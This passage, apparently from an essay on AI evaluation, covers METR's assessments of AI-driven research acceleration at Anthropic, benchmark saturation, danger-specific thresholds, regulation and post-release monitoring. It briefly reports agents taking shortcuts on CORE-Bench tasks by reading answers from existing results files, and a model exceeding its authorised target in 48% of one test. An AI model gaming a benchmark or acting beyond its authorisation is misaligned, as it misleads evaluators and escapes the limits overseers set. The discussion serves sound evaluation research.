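METR (2026) then assessed Claude Mythos 5.2, partly through a competition to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. It found the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. It was less sure whether Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but thought this unlikely. Testing could therefore rank the two models without establishing how close the better one was to replacing researchers.

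These outside assessments are useful but limited. METR does them without pay and drafts the summary, which Anthropic can edit before METR approves the final text. For its assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and used five tasks. METR says it did not check whether Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds.

### Measuring the speed of progress

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 gives two reasons why the model falls below the threshold. The company saw no sustained AI-driven doubling in the pace of progress, and the model was not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers and engineers, especially senior ones. Assessing the first reason requires a series of models, their dates and a measure that still separates them, but it doesn't require placing the model on a human scale.

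METR examined this evidence inside Anthropic for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing. The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR compared AECI's growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

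| Analysis | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but calls this a guess. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the researchers confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so progress on less well-defined work could be slower.

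The threshold of 2 lies inside the main interval, so a company that acts when the upper end passes the threshold would already have acted, while one that waits for the lower end would not. The result also depends on the baseline, because METR compares current progress with an earlier average, whereas Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. If that rate was 20% above the average, an acceleration of 1.9 relative to the average would be about 1.6 relative to the fastest sustained rate.

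The index itself is another source of doubt, because saturated tests can hide progress and training for the tests can exaggerate it. Its points may also represent unequal gains in ability, so the index could rise twice as fast without ability improving twice as fast.

Readers outside the company can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that redactions existed and whether its conclusions depended on them. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers.

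*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of the August risk report said AI had sped up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below 2 and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than any reasonable margin of error, so the public wording made the result sound more decisive than it was.

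Reviewers draw different conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the company has crossed it. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also objects to Anthropic's decision not to apply the threshold to Mythos 5.2. The published evidence supports the reviewers' demand for caution better than it supports any exact claim about the speed of research.

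### Surveys and output as evidence

Companies also ask their staff how much AI helps. Anthropic's report of February 2026 relied partly on such a survey, along with internal test suites and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It considered the survey weak evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and because earlier research had shown that people estimate such effects poorly.

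Staff can also mean very different things by "four times as productive". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a strict interpretation, in which AI is worth as much as letting every employee do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. It considered a gain that large very unlikely. On a looser interpretation, an engineer who writes four times as much code could truthfully report a fourfold gain yet finish projects only slightly sooner.

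Output figures have a similar problem. Tom's Hardware reports that a typical Anthropic engineer now merges eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that such a figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

Cotra uses a simple model to compare these estimates with the speed of progress. In the model, AI capabilities grow through more training compute and better methods. If each normally supplies half of the growth and only the methods speed up, they must improve three times as fast to double the total growth rate. Better methods require both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, so that progress in methods depends on the square root of their product, labour must become $3^2=9$ times as effective to triple that progress.

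Cotra's range is four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because new ideas become harder to find. Anthropic employees informally estimate about twelve. These estimates roughly agree, but the agreement depends heavily on the model. If methods normally supply two thirds of the growth instead of half, the required gain in labour falls from nine times to about six.

Tests without a fixed maximum would be a better replacement for saturated ones. Anthropic repeatedly asks its new models to make the same training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that the speedup rose from about threefold with Claude Opus 4 to about 52-fold with Mythos Preview. If the test had only a threefold pass mark, both models would have got the same result. The test still can't show whether a model chooses worthwhile research questions, and the code will eventually approach a speed that no model can improve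 on.

### Specific dangers and the AGI label

*'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra as probably the beginning of AGI, and that the company's president ended the press briefing with the words of the title. OpenAI's safety decisions do not depend on that label. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups capability tests under biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with separate tests for different levels of danger.

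This makes sense because uneven systems can be dangerous without being general. In the earlier example with invented profiles, System B, at the 99th percentile in programming, is a more likely source of a serious cyberattack than System C, although only C qualifies as an AGI under a strict rule. Safeguards also depend on the danger, since a filter for questions about pathogens doesn't stop a model from breaking into computers. Hendrycks and colleagues also organise their discussion of superintelligence around specific threats, including bioweapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

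A developer can also act without settling whether a model has an ability. Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons. It therefore assumes the model can, and applies filters, access controls and protection against theft. This works well if the safeguards are not too burdensome. It is harder with automated AI research, where the users are the company's own researchers.

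For a higher threshold, Anthropic asks whether a model could replace the few specialists who can develop new weapons of this kind. It tests this with experts and with people who lack the relevant speciality. In one exercise about protecting crops from a hypothetical disease, five biologists each worked with a specialist in language models. The graders could not reliably tell the plant-disease specialists' plans from those of general microbiologists. Anthropic still concluded that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the threshold, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only experts would catch.

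That conclusion may well be right, and Mowshowitz agrees with the same decision for Mythos 5.2, but he objects that Anthropic doesn't say what result would have changed the decision. In an exercise with Mythos 5.2, no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. If the company had announced beforehand that a score of 6 would trigger stronger safeguards, outsiders could have checked the decision.

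Even tests of a single danger may leave room for dispute. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes the sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks. Yet Anthropic considered Mythos Preview dangerous enough to start a programme worth over $100 million to secure critical software. Equal scores can't show whether the benchmarks missed a real difference between the models or the companies judged the same level of danger differently.

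### What laws and public institutes ask for

European law also focuses on particular risks. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. (The compute threshold described earlier determines which models the law presumes to carry this risk.)

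Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice, which adds detail. The code names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Under the code, developers should draw out a model's full abilities during tests and generally involve independent evaluators. Anthropic engages outside testers under its internal framework for complying with the code and with a Californian law on frontier AI. Neither the Act nor the code makes a developer's duties depend on whether a model is an AGI.

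Public institutes give more technical advice. In draft guidance from January 2026, the US standards agency NIST advises evaluators to define what a benchmark is supposed to measure, report statistical uncertainty and avoid claims that go beyond the results. The UK's AI Security Institute has published a protocol for experiments on *elicitation*, which means getting a model to perform at its best. Following this advice would move a test from the second row of the table at the start of this section towards the first row. It would not help with the third row, because better procedure doesn't make a test more difficult.

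### Old tests for new versions

A benchmark can show that an update has made a model worse, even if it no longer ranks the best models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) reports tests of an October update, covering health advice, false statements, resistance to manipulation and obedience to restrictions. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats many of these tests for GPT-6.1 Terra. Using the same tests each time makes the versions comparable.

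Saturation can even help here. The table compares a five-point drop from two starting scores on a 200-question test, using the same $z$-score as the discussion of saturation.

| Old version | New version | $z$-score of the drop | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 47% | 1.0 | 96, then 106 |
| 99% | 94% | 2.7 | 2, then 12 |

The first drop could easily be chance, but the second almost certainly isn't, because scores near the maximum vary less. The second is also a much greater loss of ability. A company that uses the model to fill in routine forms will care more about getting six times as many errors than about a new record in mathematics.

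An update might destroy a model's ability to solve the hardest research problems without lowering its 99% score on an old test of school mathematics. Developers therefore need easy tests to check the abilities users rely on and hard tests to check the model's most advanced abilities. The easy tests are cheap enough to run after every change.

### CORE-Bench after saturation

In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used CORE-Bench Hard to study what else a saturated benchmark can measure. In this benchmark, an AI agent must reproduce the results of a published scientific paper from its code and data, without instructions for running the code. The best agents had come close to the maximum score.

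The researchers first read the agents' logs and found 15 errors in the tasks and 20 tasks with shortcuts. In some cases, an agent could read the answer from an existing results file instead of running the analysis. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to reveal these faults. The researchers corrected the faulty tasks and added new ones to make a version with 39 tasks.

The corrected benchmark was still saturated. One agent scored 100% and the next four scored 97.4%, a difference of one task. Given the number of tasks, the 95% interval for the perfect score extends down to 91%. Scores also stayed high on 19 separate tasks, most of them from fields outside the original test, such as physics and engineering. Faulty questions and familiar subjects therefore don't fully explain the high scores.

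The benchmark still showed large effects of the scaffold. The table gives results for two models, whose reasoning settings varied somewhat between scaffolds.

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own (Claude Code or Codex CLI) | 92.3% | 94.9% |
| OpenCode | 82.1% | 84.6% |
| CORE-Agent | 100% | 51.3% |

Two of the three scaffolds show almost no difference between the models, but a tester who used only CORE-Agent would conclude that Opus 4.6 was far better. Agents using CORE-Agent mostly failed because they calculated the wrong quantity, while those using OpenCode often ran out of time or couldn't install the software the code needed. A company choosing a product can use this information even though the best accuracy scores are tied.

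Agents with the same average score can also differ in reliability. Suppose agent A always solves the same 95% of tasks and never solves the rest, while agent B has a 95% chance of solving any task on each attempt. If each attempts every task five times, A succeeds all five times on 95% of tasks and B on only 77%. But if a user can recognise a failure and retry once, B's success rate rises to 99.75% while A's stays at 95%.

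Nadgir and colleagues ran five agents five more times each. The most accurate agent was also the most consistent, though five agents are a small sample. The agents succeeded in 93% of runs but reported an average confidence of only 32%, and their confidence predicted success no better than chance. A user would therefore have to check all the results or a random sample, not just those with low confidence.

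Speed and cost can also separate systems that have saturated a benchmark. They are informative on unsaturated tests too, such as OSWorld 2.0, which measures how well a model operates a computer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports simulated results in which Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if the scores had been equal, a customer who pays by the hour would have good reason to prefer Astra.

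The CORE-Bench researchers also ran a small randomised experiment in which people reproduced 20 papers with or without an agent. Having an agent made them about twice as fast. The true gain is probably larger, because a fifth of the sessions without an agent reached the three-hour limit unfinished, whereas everyone with an agent finished. Like METR's uplift pilot, the experiment measured a benefit that accuracy scores leave out.

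Such experiments are too expensive to run for every version of a model. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) suggests standalone benchmarks for basic screening, simulated users for quick improvements and real participants before important deployments. This order also suits testing for dangerous abilities, since the harm often comes from a person working with a model. A model that can't carry out an attack alone may still help its user with the one step they couldn't do themselves.

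### Checking new measures

Old results are also useful for testing new measures. GPT-5 scores higher than the first GPT-4 on nearly every existing test. A new measure of general ability that ranks GPT-4 higher is probably wrong, whether it uses task scores, loss or the structure of the weights. Researchers can run this check on many pairs of older models whose order nobody disputes.

If a measure agrees with benchmark rankings, that supports it less strongly than disagreement would count against it. A measure based only on release date would put most pairs of older models in the right order, but it could not compare two models released on the same day. A better check includes pairs of models released at about the same time, and models with known weaknesses. For example, a measure of memory should give GPT-5 a low score for storing new facts, because GPT-5 could not do this in the 2025 AGI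 test.

A revised test also needs to be checked against the old version. Anthropic recently changed a test of virology knowledge to support the reasoning settings of newer models, and judged that its results still matched those of the old version. Without such a check, a jump in scores could come from the new software rather than the new model. The check covers only the range of models that took both versions, so it can't show that the test will still work for much stronger ones.

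### Monitoring after release

Some failures are too rare for any practical test to detect reliably. If a model does something harmful once in 10,000 uses, a test with 1,000 cases has less than a 10% chance of detecting it. A service with a million uses a day would produce about 100 such failures daily.

A perfect test result leaves considerable uncertainty about the true failure rate. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases in one test, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. The test clearly separates the two models, but if it had 300 cases, Astra's result would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 1%. At a million similar tasks a day, that would mean as many as 10,000 incidents daily.

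Developers can narrow the gap with evidence from real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the model's performance in cases that users had flagged, and forecasts misbehaviour by simulating deployment on the company's internal coding traffic. Flagged cases are likely to be harder than typical ones, so they are useful for finding faults but exaggerate how common those faults are. A random sample of real conversations gives a better estimate of the rate.

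Monitoring works best for failures that a company can notice and correct, such as a wrong answer about a tax form. It comes too late for a cyberattack that has already shut down a hospital. Monitoring that starts only on the day of public release can also be too late, because the company's own researchers may have been using the model for weeks. Any acceleration from automated AI research would first appear during that internal use.
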